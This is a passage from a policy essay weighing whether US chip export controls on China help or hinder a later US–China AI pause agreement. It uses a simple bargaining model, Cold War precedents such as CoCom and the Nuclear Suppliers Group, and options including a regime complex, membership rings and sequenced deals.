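Some people think denying China chips will help get a deal with it later. A government that is short of chips has more to gain from an agreement that restores its supply, and a slower rival leaves more time to negotiate. The Institute for Progress recommends both tighter controls and talks with China in its 2026 report. Others think denial persuades Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep their country weak, whatever American negotiators offer.

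A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Let A be how much more China values racing than pausing, and let G be the value to China of regaining foreign chips. If Washington offers to lift its controls in return for a pause, and China thinks the chance that it will keep its word is q, China accepts when:

q × G > A

Suppose A is 5 and G is 10. China then accepts if q, the probability it assigns to the promise being kept, is above one half. Without denial there would be nothing to give back, and China would keep racing. Denial therefore makes a deal possible, provided that it doesn't push q below one half.

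Suppose Chinese factories improve until foreign chips are worth only 4 to China. Even complete trust would not be enough, because 4 is less than 5. Leverage from chips is therefore temporary, and denial may shorten it by encouraging China to build its own industry. Supporters of denial need to use that leverage while G is still large.

If Chinese leaders come to fear superintelligence so much that they prefer a joint pause to a race, A is negative and they need no reward. The difficulty then is convincing each government that the other has stopped, and denial helps with that only by keeping the number of chips down. People who stress trust tend to think China is already close to this position, while those who stress leverage tend to think it isn't. Xi's calls for safety cooperation are some evidence that China is close, but it has not offered to slow its own developers.

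The US record gives reason to doubt that q is high. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions it had lifted. Its policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since 2022. A Chinese negotiator might ask why the next president or Congress would keep a promise about chips.

The United States may also use its leverage for other goals. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China to a deal on rare-earth magnets. That may have been a sensible trade, but the United States can't offer the same chips again in return for a limit on AI training. If officials want to offer looser chip controls in exchange for an AI agreement, they have to turn down other deals over those controls in the meantime.

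Lifting the controls would also give China extra chips that would help it catch up quickly if it broke the pause. The two governments could reduce this danger by placing new chips only in data centres that both can inspect, as Plan A would do. China would then get computing power for its hospitals and businesses without being free to train frontier models. It would value those chips less than ones it fully controlled, so G would be smaller.

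Another objection to relying on denial is that a bloc of democracies can't contain risks that everyone shares. If a Chinese developer lost control of a dangerous model, the harm wouldn't stop at the bloc's borders, and export controls would only have delayed it. The bloc's own developers are a more immediate concern because they are ahead and so are likely to reach dangerous abilities first. Keeping chips from China does nothing to make those developers' models safer.

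This objection is strong against a policy of denial alone. It is weaker against a bloc that uses its lead to slow down and test its models, because the bloc then puts the extra months to use. That plan is politically weak, however, because governments that justify chip denial as a way to win a race will find it hard to tell voters that they wanted the lead so they could slow down.

### Separate bodies, rings or a sequence

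Governments could use a different body for each goal. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expect a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions instead of a single world authority. Each body can then have the members its goal requires. Existing institutions already look like a regime complex, with Pax Silica for supply, the network of AI institutes for testing, EU law for market standards and a US–China channel for incidents.

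A state can be the target of one international body and a partner in another, as the Soviet Union was during the Cold War. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. Yet in 1975 the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons. It remained both a member of that group and a target of CoCom until it broke up in 1991. It also signed missile treaties with the United States in 1972 and 1987.

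This is good evidence against the claim that denial makes every deal impossible, but the comparison is too favorable to the AI case. By 1972 the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal that rivaled the American one, and it built its missiles without Western parts, so limits on missiles didn't freeze it in a weak position. With AI, the parties to a pause would have to count the same chips that denial withholds. A more equal China would find a pause easier to accept, but Gan's model suggests the pause would also be harder to keep.

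Separate bodies don't stop governments from linking issues, either. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan, even though the talks had their own officials and subject. A new round of chip controls could end an AI dialogue in the same way. Officials should at least avoid making the incident channel depend on good relations, because the two governments will need it most when relations are bad.

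A core group with outer rings is simpler to run. A few capable states take on demanding duties, and others accept lighter ones in return for some benefits. Pax Silica has moved towards this form, with ten governments in the San Francisco group, 25 signatories to the main declaration and 35 to the statement on AI opportunity. Rings work well when the outer goals are milder versions of the core's. For example, all members might share test methods, while only the core exchanges sensitive results.

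A single set of rings can't serve goals that need opposite memberships. China could hardly sit in the outer ring of a coalition whose core planned to cut off its chip supply. A coalition for a pause could have its own rings, with the United States and China at the centre, as Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty. The next ring would hold the states with factories, memory and lithography machines, and the last would hold everyone else. Adding China to Pax Silica's present rings would not produce this arrangement.

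Governments could also pursue the goals in sequence, first denying chips to China and later lifting the controls in exchange for a pause. This makes the best use of leverage, but only if somebody has the authority to lift the controls. Laws often outlive their purpose. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union, largely because the Soviet government was preventing Jews from emigrating. Emigration was free by the early 1990s, yet the restriction applied to Russia until 2012. A president could offer chip access much more convincingly if Congress put the terms for lifting the controls in the law that imposed them.

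Allies would also have to agree to the switch. The Netherlands and Japan would be giving up sales for the first coalition and would want a say in when ASML and Nikon could sell again. They have had little reason so far to expect that say, since American senators introduced the MATCH Act only four months after Trump approved H200 sales to China. After such treatment, they will probably ask for firmer promises before they follow Washington into a second coalition.
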